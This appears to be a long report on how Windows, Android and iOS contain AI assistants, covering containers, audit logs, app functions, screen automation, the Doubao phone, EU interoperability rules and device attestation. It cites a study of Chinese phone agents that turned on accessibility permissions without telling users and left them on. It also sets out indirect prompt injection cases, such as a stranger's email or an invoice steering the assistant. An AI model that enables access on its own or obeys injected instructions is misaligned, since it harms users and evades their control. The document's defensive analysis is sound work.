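The containers do much less to protect an assistant from the rest of the computer. Malware running under the user's account could read the harness's files or change its policy. Microsoft uses a protected area called an enclave to guard against this kind of access in Recall, the Windows feature that stores screenshots.

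### Records of what the agent did

According to Clubic, MXC provides activity reports only for process containers on Windows. Some other containers can be monitored in other ways. Activity in a session container appears under the agent's own account, and Microsoft (2026) has extended Defender for Endpoint, its security-monitoring product for companies, to receive events from Linux containers.

Even where the reports exist, they mostly cover operations outside the policy. The edit to the deployment script was permitted, so a list of refused operations would not include it. An investigator would also need a record of ordinary file changes. In 2025, Microsoft adopted the principle that Windows should be able to verify an agent's actions against an audit log that reveals tampering. Such a log would be a much fuller record than a list of refusals.

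A log also has to show who acted. If an agent runs in the user's session and deletes a client's folder, Windows may record only that the user's account deleted it. In a session container, the agent has a separate account, with either a local identity or one from Entra, Microsoft's service for managing companies' accounts. Windows can then attribute everything in the container to that identity.

Microsoft plans to mark the processes and tokens of agents that run in the user's own session. This would improve the logs and could also let a company treat an agent differently from the employee who started it. For example, the payroll system could admit an employee but refuse the employee's agent, which would be stricter than Chrome's business controls.

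At the October release, *Microsoft Execution Containers* described this use of Entra as coming "soon", along with the extension of Agent 365, Microsoft's product for supervising agents, to MXC containers on people's computers. Clubic reported that administrators would also soon be able to use Intune, which manages companies' computers, to limit process containers regardless of what the developer had allowed. Until then, a company largely depends on the developer's policy, which raises the same question as websites' policies about who should write the rules.

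Microsoft's statements in late November, after its annual Ignite conference, did not make clear which of the controls promised in October companies could already use. Microsoft said that agents' processes and tokens "can be tagged", but still said that Entra "will help" tell an agent's actions from a person's. It also listed Agent 365 and Intune among the products to which companies could connect their agents. Tags and a central console would not bring back the deleted folder, although a rule set through Intune might have stopped the agent from reaching it.

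### How far the containers have been tested

During the preview, Microsoft told developers not to treat any MXC policy as a security boundary, and said that some of the policies its software generated were too permissive. It removed the warning on 6 October 2026, the day before the release, but no container changed at that moment, according to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*. The notes recommend treating MXC as protection against accidents more than against a determined attacker.

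That advice seems sensible for now, because independent evidence is scarce. Holmwood's study, the most detailed outside account, explains how Microsoft built the isolation in the preview but explicitly does not test whether it holds. It also covers only the June code, and Microsoft kept developing the software for four more months.

When MXC reached the front page of Hacker News in October, one programmer claimed to have escaped from a container but gave no evidence when asked. Another counted about 350,000 lines of code, which would be a lot to trust in a program that mainly configures other mechanisms, but a third replied that at least half of those lines were comments or tests. MXC's translation of a policy into settings for AppContainer, the Windows kernel and the hypervisor is less certain than those mechanisms, which are much older. An error in that translation could leave a folder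 exposed even if the kernel worked perfectly.

An outside check found a fault in the preview. Crabbox's *Microsoft Execution Containers Provider*, the documentation for a tool that runs commands in MXC, reports that MXC version 0.6.1 listed its newest form of process container as present on standard Windows 11 installations on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Programs failed to start in the container because Windows had the necessary features switched off. The fault prevented programs from running but did not let them escape. Crabbox now tests the container by starting a harmless program in it, which is more reliable than relying on MXC's report. A company could test the coding agent's table in a similar way, by having a program try to change a copy of the production configuration and confirming that Windows blocks the change.

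## Phones: functions that apps offer and screens that the assistant operates

On a phone, every app already has the kind of separate identity that Microsoft's agent workspace gives an assistant. Android assigns each app its own internal user account at installation, and the kernel stops other apps from opening its private files. iOS confines each app to a container, with much the same effect. This arrangement, called an app sandbox, prevents a photo viewer from opening a tax return stored in an accounting app, even though both apps belong to the same person.

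An app needs permission to reach most things outside its sandbox. Android grants minor permissions automatically, asks the user about sensitive ones such as access to the camera and contacts, and reserves the most powerful ones for software signed by the phone's maker or another approved company. No ordinary permission prompt lets one app read another's chat history or press its buttons.

The same limits apply to an assistant that runs as an app, such as Gemini. It can get past them if another app's developer offers functions for it to call, or if the operating system lets it read that app's screen and tap as the user would.

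### One function call on Android

Android 16 introduced AppFunctions, which lets developers choose which parts of their apps assistants can use. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* compares it to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, but with calls that stay on the phone.

Suppose a user asks Gemini for a reminder to collect a parcel from work at 5 pm. The developer of a task app has already declared a function called "createTask", which takes a title and, optionally, a time and a place. Google's software library turned that declaration into a file describing the function, and Android added it to an index. Gemini searches the index, picks the function and fills in the details.

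Gemini then sends the call to Android, which decides whether to pass it on. The programmer utzcoz traced the next steps in Android's published source code. Android checks that the caller is the app it claims to be and that no company policy forbids the call. It also checks that the caller has the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission and access to this particular task app, and that the function is switched on. If the call passes these checks, Android connects to the task app and gives it the request along with the caller's name and signing details. The task app creates the reminder and returns it through Android to Gemini.

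Several browser assistants lacked this kind of caller authentication. A coupon app could not impersonate Gemini, because Android checks any claimed identity against the one it assigned to the app.

According to utzcoz, any app can obtain the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission, but to call functions it must also be on a list of approved agents, which identifies each agent by its name and signing certificate. The list can change without a new version of Android. Google says only a limited number of apps and assistants can use the whole system during its experimental phase. In May 2026, Gemini's use of AppFunctions was still in a private preview for outside developers.

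9to5Google's *Google details MCP-like ‘AppFunctions’ that let Gemini use Android apps* reported in February that Gemini already used AppFunctions for calendars, notes and tasks in Google's apps and in phone makers' default apps. On Samsung's Galaxy S26, it could also fetch pictures from the Gallery app, such as those of the user's cat.

### How narrow a function is

A function usually gives an assistant much less power than a login does. Google's sample code for a note-taking app offers functions to list, create and edit notes, but none to delete them. An assistant with only these functions could still destroy a note by replacing its text with a blank line. The listing function returns every note, so an assistant looking for a shopping list would also receive a note containing a door code. A developer could prevent this by instead offering a search function that returns only matching notes.

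Users have less control over individual functions. In the code that utzcoz examined, access applies to a pair of apps, such as Gemini and the notes app, so a user who wants Gemini to create notes apparently also has to let it list and edit them. A phone's maker can also grant access in advance, and that access remains unless someone denies it.

Apps can control access to files more precisely. An app's answer can include temporary permission to open particular files, so a gallery could share four cat photos and keep the rest of the album private. This permission is close to a capability in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense.

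None of this stops indirect prompt injection. One of Google's examples is a request to find a noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. Gemini calls the email app's search function, reads the result and calls the shopping app. If a stranger has sent an email that also matches the search, its text reaches the model too. That text could lead Gemini to add truffle oil to the list or call a different function. Android would verify that the call came from Gemini and allow it.

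### App Intents and Siri

Apple's equivalent is App Intents, introduced with iOS 16 in 2022. A developer defines an action, such as sending a message or starting a workout, along with the details it needs. Siri and the Shortcuts app can then run the action without tapping through the app's screens. As with AppFunctions, the developer decides which actions to offer.

App Intents lets developers attach conditions to an action, such as requiring the user to unlock the phone or pausing for confirmation. A messaging app might show the recipient and text before sending, but a developer who considers an action harmless can omit the confirmation. The protection therefore varies from app to app, unless Siri adds its own confirmation.

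Siri can also get information about what is on the screen from the app. A developer can link the photo or document on display to an item that Siri recognises, so that "send this to Sam" refers to one particular photo. Siri can then request the item from the app instead of using a screenshot to distinguish the photo from an advert. However, if the item is an email, its text may still contain hostile instructions.

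In May 2026, a month before Apple was due to unveil iOS 27, MacRumors said in *Google Previews Android 17 With 'Gemini Intelligence'* (2026) that Apple would soon bring this kind of screen awareness to iPhones. App Intents doesn't give Siri a general ability to tap buttons. To the extent that Siri in iOS 27 acts through App Intents, it can do only what developers have offered in other companies' apps, wherever Apple processes the request.

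### A second screen for the assistant

Google did not want to wait for every developer to write functions. In February, *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) announced that Gemini would also operate apps through their screens, starting with a preview on the Galaxy S26 and some Pixel 10 phones. It promised that this would require "zero code" from developers.

Some assistants had already been operating screens through accessibility features, which let people with disabilities control a phone hands-free. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes a Chinese study of six phones with AI agents. The agents switched on accessibility permissions without telling the user, and could then see bank card passwords and chat logs. Some switched the permissions off after the task, but others left them on after booking a ride.

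Google's system, called Computer Control, is more contained. When a user holds down the power button and asks for a pizza, for example, Gemini requests a session and lists the apps it needs to operate. Android can ask the user to allow this once, allow it always or refuse. If the user agrees, Android creates a virtual display, a second screen that exists only in software, and opens the pizza app there. Gemini receives screenshots of that display and sends back taps, swipes and text, while the user does something else on the real screen.

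The user can follow the task through notifications or a live view, stop it, or take over. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Gemini may also ask the user to confirm a plan first, and the user completes the final step, such as placing the order.

Operating an app through its screens is slow. In the code that utzcoz examined, Android waits two seconds after a tap before reporting that the screen has settled. An assistant that took 20 taps to reorder a pizza, and waited for this signal after each one, would spend 40 seconds waiting. A function offered by the app could reorder the pizza in one call.

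### What Android enforces during a session

Android's strict mode lets the assistant open only the apps it named at the start. utzcoz also found a looser mode, in which the assistant could open almost any app. Both modes block the part of Android that displays permission prompts, so a hijacked assistant cannot tap "Allow" to give itself access to the microphone. Android also does not start a session while the phone is locked.

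Inside the pizza app, the assistant has the user's ambient authority, including their login, saved addresses and payment card. Android does not distinguish the button that empties the basket from the one that buys its contents. McCullough says Google designed Gemini to alert users before sensitive steps such as purchases. None of the Android checks that utzcoz lists concerns purchases, so this alert appears to depend on Gemini detecting the step. The app may add its own check, such as a fingerprint before payment.

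In *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, Siddiqui (2026) tested Gemini’s task automation with Zomato, an Indian food delivery app. Gemini found the restaurant and the dish, chose the right portion, added a free dessert and stopped so that he could pay.

Google's advice is more cautious than its demonstrations. In a prerelease version of the Google app, Android Authority found text advising users to supervise Gemini closely and to avoid using screen automation for emergencies or sensitive information. According to the same text, trained reviewers would see screenshots of the apps, which might include an order for medicine, if the user had left the Keep Activity setting on.

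### Which apps Gemini can operate

The preview covered selected food delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps in the United States and Korea. According to Siddiqui, it began in March with six apps, including Uber and Starbucks, and in July Google spoke of more than 40. On 12 November, he found 114 on a list that Google's servers send to phones with Android 17. Another 20 appeared in a test version of Android.

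Each entry on the list combines an app's name with its signing certificate, so a fake Zomato app with the right name would not qualify. Google can extend the list quickly, and it had grown by eight apps in two days. Apps not on the list, such as Zomato's rival Swiggy, don't work with the feature. Gemini also could not yet operate Microsoft Word and Outlook, although both were on the list.

Because developers don't have to write any code, an app's presence on the list is weak evidence that its developer agreed. McCullough says Google was working with a small group of developers, which may not include the developers of all 114 apps.

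Google began releasing Android 17 on 16 June 2026, according to Moon (2026), in *Google launches 'bubble' multi-tasking and foldable gaming mode with Android 17*. Google's *What's new for enterprise in Android 17* says the system prevents automation inside work profiles, the separate area of a phone that holds an employer's apps. On company-owned phones, administrators can also switch automation off in the personal area. In the earlier code, utzcoz had found no company controls for screen automation. These restrictions will matter more if Gemini starts operating Outlook and Teams, which often hold an employer's messages.

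The announcement in May promised that the assistant would handle a wider range of tasks, such as booking a fitness class. Business Standard's *Google previews Android 17 features ahead of I/O* (2026) reported that users would still give final approval.

### The Doubao phone

On 1 December 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, launched its Doubao phone assistant on the Nubia M153, a phone made by ZTE. The assistant could compare a product's price across several shopping apps and order it from the cheapest, leaving the user to pay. Caixin Global (2025) lists Taobao, JD.com and Trip.com among the apps it could operate.

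ZTE gave ByteDance's assistant INJECT_EVENTS, a permission that phone makers usually reserve for their own system software. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) reports that the assistant could read the screen and simulate touches in other apps. The companies behind those apps had not agreed to this.

Within days, users found that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, was logging them out with a warning about an abnormal login environment. The apps of two large banks told them to disable the assistant before continuing. Citing Nikkei Asia, *Why ByteDance's AI phone is getting blocked by China's biggest apps* (Singh, 2025) adds Taobao and the payment app Alipay to the list.

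WeChat said it had taken no specific action against Doubao and that its routine security controls had probably reacted. This is plausible because software that taps through a payment app looks a lot like fraud. ByteDance replied that the assistant used the permission only with the user's explicit consent, did not make payments or verify the user's identity, and did not store screen content in the cloud.

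Sacks describes a video that seems to conflict with the last of these assurances. It showed a user's bank balance appearing on other devices where the user was logged in to Doubao. The assistant may have mentioned the balance in a chat, which then synchronised. The video has since disappeared, so it provides little evidence of what ByteDance stored.

On 5 December, ByteDance said it would scale the assistant back, but appealed to users' right to use AI (China Daily, 2025). It suspended the functions for games, banking and online payments. Some media claimed that regulators had summoned the company's executives, but a source told TechNode (2025) that this was untrue.

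### Letting apps refuse

ByteDance tried again in September 2026 with a consumer version and a new phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra. Global Times' *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* reported that operating other apps was now a beta feature. ByteDance also published the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which lets developers declare what the assistant may do in their apps. *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单，腾讯阿里快手美团关联生态应用榜上有名* (罗, 2026) reported that a developer can forbid all operations or only some, such as taking screenshots, simulating input or changing content.

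The default changed after 30 days. According to *字節豆包手機推AI自動操作App 微信、淘寶等155款應用拒接入*, a Hong Kong commentary by 萬, the assistant would at first generally leave an app alone unless its developer had agreed. From 14 October, ByteDance would gradually let it operate apps whose developers had not refused, depending on the risk. A small developer who had never heard of SAEP could therefore be included.

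Large companies did respond. The list of refusals published that day contained 155 apps, according to 中国宁波网's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026), although 罗 counted 153:

| Company or group | Apps that refused |
|---|---|
| Tencent and associates | 66 |
| Alibaba and associates | 23 |
| Kuaishou and associates | 14 |
| Meituan and associates | 11 |
| Ezviz and associates | 7 |
| Others, including banks and mobile networks | 34 |

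A week later the list had grown to 166. Zaobao's *豆包手机助手主动限制AI对金融类应用的操作能力* reported that ByteDance had also decided to restrict the assistant in banking, payment and credit apps, whether or not their developers had objected.

The refusals show which apps do not consent, but they may not be a security boundary. ByteDance both keeps the list and makes the assistant. Unless ZTE's system software also blocks the taps, an app that has refused depends on the assistant following the list. WeChat's logouts were cruder but did not depend on ByteDance's cooperation.

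### Should the user's permission be enough?

The case for user choice is that the account and the phone belong to the user. Someone who may compare prices on Taobao by hand can reasonably expect to use a tool to do it. People who can't see the screen already rely on software that reads other companies' apps aloud, and it would be bad if every developer had to approve that software first.

Companies also have commercial reasons to refuse. Shopping apps earn money from adverts and from deciding which products appear first, and an assistant that picks the product takes over some of their influence on what users buy. Zhou Jingping of the security firm Knownsec told Li and colleagues that internet companies see user data as their lifeline. ByteDance has similar interests because it also runs shopping and advertising businesses.

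The case for requiring an app's consent before an assistant operates it is strongest where a mistake affects someone besides the user. A security executive quoted by Singh asked who would be responsible if a customer said Doubao had sent money to the wrong person. The customer can accept the risk of losing their own money, but not legal liability on the bank's behalf. Messaging apps have a related problem because chats include messages from people who never agreed to let an assistant read them.

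Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, told the university he was surprised that ZTE had granted such access without the developers' consent. Similarly, under a Chinese industry guideline published on the day of the phone's launch, agents must not get around an app's verification measures by imitating a user. The guideline envisaged authorisation from both the user and the app, which it acknowledged would take time to build.

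The list of refusals suggests mixed motives. Security explains the banks' refusals well. It also partly explains the refusal by Tencent's game *Honor of Kings*, since players have good reason to object to opponents controlled by software. It is a less convincing explanation for the chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi, which compete with Doubao. SAEP would have let a shop forbid purchases while still allowing price comparisons, so a shop's complete refusal needs more justification than the risk of a mistaken payment.

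A fair rule would probably let apps block particular operations for stated reasons, but make it harder for them to block every assistant except their own. Google's system raises the same competition problem, except that Google, rather than an app, can exclude rival assistants. According to utzcoz, only assistants signed with approved keys can use Computer Control, which keeps out most of Gemini's rivals unless European Union rules require Google to admit them.

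### Functions and screen control compared

Several Chinese companies have turned to authorised connections. 世界新聞網's *中國AI代理熱 引爆平台生態戰* reports that Alibaba's Qwen assistant can book hotels and order food through Alibaba's own apps, with a full log of its actions. An assistant from the AI company StepFun works through agreements with nearly a hundred companies. Even Tencent, which refused Doubao, is working with phone makers such as Honor to let their assistants call some WeChat functions with authorisation, according to 聯合新聞網's *不願讓AI操作 豆包手機遭逾百款App拒絕*.

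The two routes on Android differ as follows:

| | Functions that the app offers | Control through the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of scope | The functions that the developer wrote, usually all of them together | Almost anything the user could do in the app |
| The app's consent | The developer has to write the functions | The developer does not have to do anything |
| Hostile content | Text in the function's result | Everything visible, including adverts and reviews |
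| Record | A seven-day log of calls | Notifications and a live view |

Functions also make it easier to defend against hostile content. A search function can return an email's sender, subject and text as separate items, which would let the harness label the text as untrusted, as CaMeL and SPIDES do. A screenshot mixes the restaurant's prices with a stranger's review in one image. Google's overview doesn't describe such labels, so for now this is more a possible defence than an existing one.

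In the version of the function log that utzcoz describes, each entry records the assistant, the app, and the time and duration of the call, but the listed fields do not include the function's name or the details that the assistant supplied. If a note turned out to be blank, the log could show that Gemini had called the notes app at 2.03 pm, but not whether it had read the note or overwritten it. The assistant itself also reports whether a call came from a user's request or a scheduled task.

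An app can keep a better record when an assistant calls its functions than when it operates the screen, because Android identifies the caller. A bank that offered a transfer function could log that Gemini requested £200 for a named person at a certain time, and could refuse larger amounts from any assistant. With screen control, the bank may see only the taps. Attestation could confirm that the phone is genuine, but an assistant could still be operating it. The function log would establish whether Gemini had requested a mistaken transfer, but not who should repay it.

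These advantages shrink if an assistant can use both routes with the same app. The developer of the sample notes app left out a delete function, but if Google added the app to its list for screen automation, Gemini could open it on the virtual display and tap the delete button. Utzcoz found no connection between the code for the two systems, so refusing an assistant access to an app's functions would not by itself stop it from operating the app's screen.

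## European Union rules on rival assistants' access to phone features

The European Union has ordered Google to let rival assistants use Computer Control, Android's system for operating apps through their screens, by August 2027. The order also covers AppFunctions and nine other Android features. Google has appealed, saying the order will weaken Android's security.

The dispute is hard to judge because the same restriction can protect users and limit competition. Android's list of approved agents keeps out careless companies whose assistants would follow instructions in any email they read, but it also keeps out careful companies whose assistants might be better than Gemini. Google controls the list and benefits when Gemini has no competition, so it has a motive to describe a commercial restriction as a security measure. Rivals have a motive to describe a sensible precaution as unfair exclusion.

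### The duty and its exception

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law from 2022, places extra duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms other businesses rely on to reach customers. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, designated Google a gatekeeper for Android and several other services in September 2023.

Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies effective interoperability, free of charge, with the same features that "are available to, or used by, that gatekeeper" for its own services. If Gemini can add an item to a shopping-list app, for example, a rival assistant must be able to do so too. Because the duty depends on what the gatekeeper's own services get, a company can avoid it by withholding a feature from its own assistant.

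Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair* reproduces the exception, which allows "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to stop this access from damaging the "integrity" of the gatekeeper's operating system, virtual assistant or features. On an ordinary reading, a measure is strictly necessary only if nothing milder would protect the system as well, and proportionate only if the protection justifies the burden on rivals. The measures must also be "duly justified by the gatekeeper", so the gatekeeper has to show that they meet both tests.

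The word "integrity" is hard to interpret because the exception mentions neither security nor privacy. The Commission read it narrowly in March 2025, when it ordered Apple to open iPhone features such as Bluetooth pairing to other companies' devices. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, quotes the Commission's view that lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as justifications and rejected them. The Commission also said that Apple could not restrict third parties merely because it did not trust them, since nobody else could verify that judgement.

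This reading suits headphones better than assistants. A hijacked assistant could email the user's notes to a stranger while Android itself kept working normally. A restriction meant only to prevent such leaks might therefore fall outside the exception, even though they are one of the main harms of indirect prompt injection. ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, questions whether the narrow doctrine can last, given the more sensitive access that assistants need.

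EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a think-tank paper, argues that the DMA conflicts with another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, whose "secure by design" principle favours limiting access to what is strictly necessary. The conflict seems smaller than the paper suggests, because Google could apply the same narrow limits to Gemini and rival assistants without breaching Article 6(7).

### The Commission's Android decision

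The Commission opened specification proceedings on 27 January 2026, which give it six months to specify what a gatekeeper must do to comply. The result is binding, but the proceedings cannot end in a fine. Google's competition lawyer Clare Kelly told Android Authority (2026) that further rules, "often driven by competitor grievances", would compromise privacy, security and innovation.

The draft measures followed on 27 April. According to Beebom, Google called them an "unwarranted intervention" that would force it to open sensitive hardware. ICLE argued in its reply to the consultation that the draft did not adequately address the risks of giving outsiders privileged access to sensor data, stored app data and screen automation.

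Apple also objected, although the draft concerned a competitor's product. It accused the Commission of extending interoperability to uses that a gatekeeper does not pursue with its own services (Apple, 2026). Apple has an interest in the outcome because the Commission could apply the same reasoning to the iPhone.

Rivals' own arguments are less visible because their replies were available to Google but not to the public, according to the European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026). Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, has published an economic case for opening Android, arguing that regulators' choices now will determine whether one dominant firm or several competitors provide the next generation of AI services. The Commission complains more specifically that Google reserves many of the key features almost exclusively for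 Gemini, while about 60% of Europe's mobile users have Android devices.

The Commission adopted its final decision on 16 July. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features and allows Google to require certification for five of them:

| Purpose | Open without certification | Google may require certification |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Long press on the home button; wake words | None |
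| Understanding the user's situation | Live data from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | App data stored on the phone; suggestions based on context |
| Acting | None | Functions offered by apps; screen automation; system settings |
| Running | Android's on-device models; the assistant's own on-device models; work in the background | None |

Oddly, an assistant may need certification to create a note but not to receive live camera and microphone data. One possible reason is that people already understand and control camera and microphone access through Android's permission prompts. The decision gives rivals this data under the same conditions for user consent and awareness that apply to Google. But consent gives little protection if the user later opens a private document while the assistant is still receiving the screen's contents.

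The decision also affects the dispute over whether apps can refuse assistants. The Commission says assistants may call functions only for tasks that both the app and the user have made available. For screen automation, it mentions only the user's consent. Companies that object to Gemini operating their apps might soon have several assistants operating them.

Google must publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must start accepting applications. Google or an independent certifier then has four weeks to assess each application. The terms may cover privacy, security and integrity but cannot add commercial requirements. Most of the measures must be ready in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Google has another year to add the ability to listen for several assistants' wake words at once.

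Wolters Kluwer argues that certification gives Google much of the discretion that the Commission denied Apple. Google approves the outside certifiers, appoints the body that hears appeals and can revoke certificates. With "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could seriously harm users, it can also suspend an assistant. The criteria require an assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is much harder to check than whether an app has a particular permission.

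Some vetting is reasonable, given how easily researchers have hijacked assistants. Google's control over appeals is harder to defend, because a company that competes with the applicants should not choose who reviews its decisions about them. The final decision also requires fewer of Google's progress reports to be public than the draft did, so outsiders will have less evidence to challenge its choices.

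On 29 September, Google said it had appealed to the EU's General Court against the Android decision and a separate order to share search data. Its competition director said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*. Google also asked the court for a temporary suspension, but a November analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes, *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), reports that this request appeared to concern only the search data. If so, the Android deadlines still apply while the court considers the appeal.

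### Why Apple held back Siri

Apple announced on 8 June 2026 that its redesigned assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones or iPads in the EU with that year's new operating systems. The Straits Times' *Apple delays Siri AI for iPhone users in the EU* reports that the assistant can draw on the user's screen, messages, emails and photos. Apple still planned to offer it on the Mac in the EU. Wolters Kluwer lists Android, iOS, iPadOS and Windows, but not macOS, as the operating systems subject to Article 6(7), which would explain why Apple treated the Mac differently.

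Apple blamed the Commission's "extreme interpretation" of the law, which it said would force it to give any virtual assistant direct access to private data without essential protections. MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) reports that Apple had proposed a Trusted System Agent, an intermediary that would let other assistants safely use the same capabilities as Siri. Apple planned to introduce it over 18 months, but said the Commission rejected the proposal. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said there was no timetable for a European release.

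Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that nothing in the DMA prevented Apple from launching Siri AI and that the decision was Apple's alone. He said Apple had failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards. It had instead asked for an exemption of at least 18 months from its interoperability obligations, as PYMNTS's *EU Rejects Apple’s Claims Over Siri AI Delay in Europe* reports. In the Associated Press' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), Regnier said the Commission would not grant the exemption, just as a police officer would not exempt a driver from the speed limit.

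Both sides may be describing the same proposal. If Siri had launched immediately and its rivals had gained access over the following 18 months, Apple could call that a gradual introduction and the Commission could call it an exemption. Judging the proposal would require knowing when each capability would have reached other assistants.

The intermediary could be good engineering, because it could give an assistant the one photo it needed without access to the whole library, which is a form of capability scoping. But Siri would need to use the same intermediary, or one that was no faster and no less restrictive. Otherwise, Apple would be asking rivals to accept limits it did not consider necessary for its own assistant.

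Google, by contrast, launched Gemini on Android in Europe before dealing with the regulators. As a result, Android users in Europe have an advanced assistant built into their phones but still have a limited choice of alternatives, while iPhone users there have to wait for Apple's assistant.

### Would the exception justify blocking function calls?

Suppose a small company makes an assistant and wants it to be allowed to call functions in other apps. Google refuses to add the assistant to Android's list of approved agents, saying it might follow instructions hidden in an email.

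That risk alone would not justify the refusal, because Google's own assistant has it too, as Zenity Labs showed with Gemini in Chrome. Google would need evidence that the rival posed a materially greater risk. It could give both assistants the same functions, show each 200 hostile emails and count how often each made a harmful call. If Gemini did so 8 times and the rival 10 times, the difference could easily be due to chance, and excluding the rival would protect very few people. If the rival did so 80 times, Google would have a good reason to exclude it until it improved.

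Even the second result would justify only a minimum standard that any assistant could meet, not reserving the permission for Gemini. Google would also have to show that the harm concerned integrity, at least if the court adopted the Commission's narrow reading. An assistant that repeatedly changed system settings against the user's wishes would be a clearer example of harm to integrity than one that revealed a shopping list.

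Google would then have to explain why milder measures were insufficient. An independent tester could run the 200 emails before approving an assistant, which would make "adequately hardened" measurable. But many assistants run on remote servers, where a company could replace the tested model the next day. Testing every new version would be safer, but if each test took four weeks, a company that released a new model every month would spend most of its time waiting. Shorter tests after minor changes, along with the power to suspend an assistant, would be a workable compromise.

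Attestation could help Android confirm that the certified app was running on an unmodified phone. That would stop a counterfeit app from using the real assistant's approval. It would not show whether the real assistant would follow instructions in a hostile email, or which model was running on the company's server.

Narrower permissions would do more to limit the harm. If Android granted access to each of an app's functions separately instead of all at once, a rival assistant could have permission to create notes but not to read existing ones. A hostile email could then make the assistant fill the notes app with junk, but the assistant could not use that permission to steal a door code. The same limit would also protect Gemini users.

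These measures make it hard to defend a complete ban on rivals calling functions as strictly necessary. Certification seems reasonable for a function that sends messages or money but excessive for one that only creates a note, yet the Commission's decision allows Google to require it for both. One criterion is "advanced reasoning capabilities", although a simple assistant that can only file notes may be safer without them. The decision does provide a separate process for other kinds of service.

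Google has a stronger case for restricting screen automation, because it cannot easily separate the harmless buttons in another company's app from the dangerous ones. Narrow permissions therefore offer less protection, and security has to depend more on vetting.

An assistant can also get these powers through a commercial agreement with a phone maker. ZTE, for example, let ByteDance's assistant operate other apps. In the EU, the decision still lets phone makers preinstall an assistant or make it the default, and charge for doing so. But Google may not require an assistant to be the default before it can use the 11 features. If a phone maker could give a partner the same access without certification, Google would find it harder to argue that other assistants must be certified for security reasons.

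## Checking the device: app and device attestation, and the Windows Recall enclave

Before a company lets an assistant app access someone's email, it may want to check whether the app is genuine and whether anyone has altered the phone's operating system. It can't rely on the operating system's own report, because an altered system could falsify it.

### The malicious-host problem

Computer scientists studied this problem in the 1990s with mobile agents, programs that moved from one computer to another while running. *Security for Mobile Agents* (Farmer, Guttman and Swarup, 1996) describes an agent that visits the servers of two competing airlines to find and book a flight. The second server can raise the first airline's fares in the agent's memory, or skip to the part of the agent's code that books with the second airline. The first server can change the number of seats from two to 100,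 so that the agent fills the rival's cheap flight with fake bookings.

The paper found no reliable way to tell whether someone had tampered with the software that ran the agent. A checking program on the same computer might also be altered, and so might a program that checked the checker. Test tasks would not reliably reveal tampering either, because someone careful would make the software misbehave only in rare cases that mattered.

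Yee (1997) noted in *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents* that an agent also could not keep a cryptographic key secret, because a malicious server could see its complete internal state. Farmer and colleagues therefore expected the agent only to reserve the flight, and the customer to pay separately.

*Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts* (1998) argued that some mobile code can compute privately without tamper-resistant hardware, contrary to what it reported as the general belief. A host can run programs in encrypted form if they calculate certain mathematical functions. This helps an embedded assistant only a little, because the user needs to read its answers on the host's screen.

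Farmer and colleagues note in a footnote that, given some assurance about a host's hardware and operating system, one can ensure that a valid version of a program is running. Phones now use this approach. The assurance has to start from a root of trust, usually a chip holding a private key that the operating system cannot read. As the device starts, each piece of software measures the next one before running it. A measurement is usually a hash, a short value calculated from the software that changes if the software does. The chip can then sign a statement about what started.

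The decision also has to be made outside the host's control. If code on the phone decided whether to continue, a modified operating system could skip that code. A remote server can instead enforce the decision by withholding something the phone needs, such as a decryption key, the user's data or access to a model.

### How an attestation exchange works

*RFC 9334*, from the internet standards body the IETF, names three roles in attestation. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. The verifier assesses that evidence, and the relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the device. For example, a healthcare system might refuse to send patient records to a computer that is not known to be in a good state. One organisation can fill more than one role.

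A typical exchange has five steps:

1. The relying party or verifier sends a challenge, a random value that it will accept only once.
2. The device measures the software, or retrieves measurements that it made while starting.
3. A protected key signs the measurements together with the challenge.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of accepted values.
5. The relying party receives the result and releases the data or refuses.

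Suppose a user tells an assistant's phone app to "send my latest invoice to Sam", and the assistant's server has access to the user's email. The server sends the app the challenge 7F3A. The app hashes the request and the challenge together, which gives C41E (real values are much longer). It then asks Google's Play Integrity service for a token tied to C41E.

Google assesses the phone and the app and returns a protected token containing its verdicts, the hash and the time. The app passes the token to the assistant's server with the request. The server recalculates the hash from the request it received, gets C41E, checks the other details and sends the invoice.

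An attacker could interfere in several ways:

| What the attacker does | What the server finds |
|---|---|
| Sends the same request and token again at a later time | The server has already accepted 7F3A once, and the token is old |
| Keeps the token but replaces Sam's address | The new request no longer produces the hash C41E |
| Adds code to the app that copies every message | The app's signing certificate does not match Google's records |
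| Runs the genuine app on a phone with obvious signs of compromise | Google's device verdict is blank |
| Hides an instruction in the invoice for the model to follow | Every check passes |

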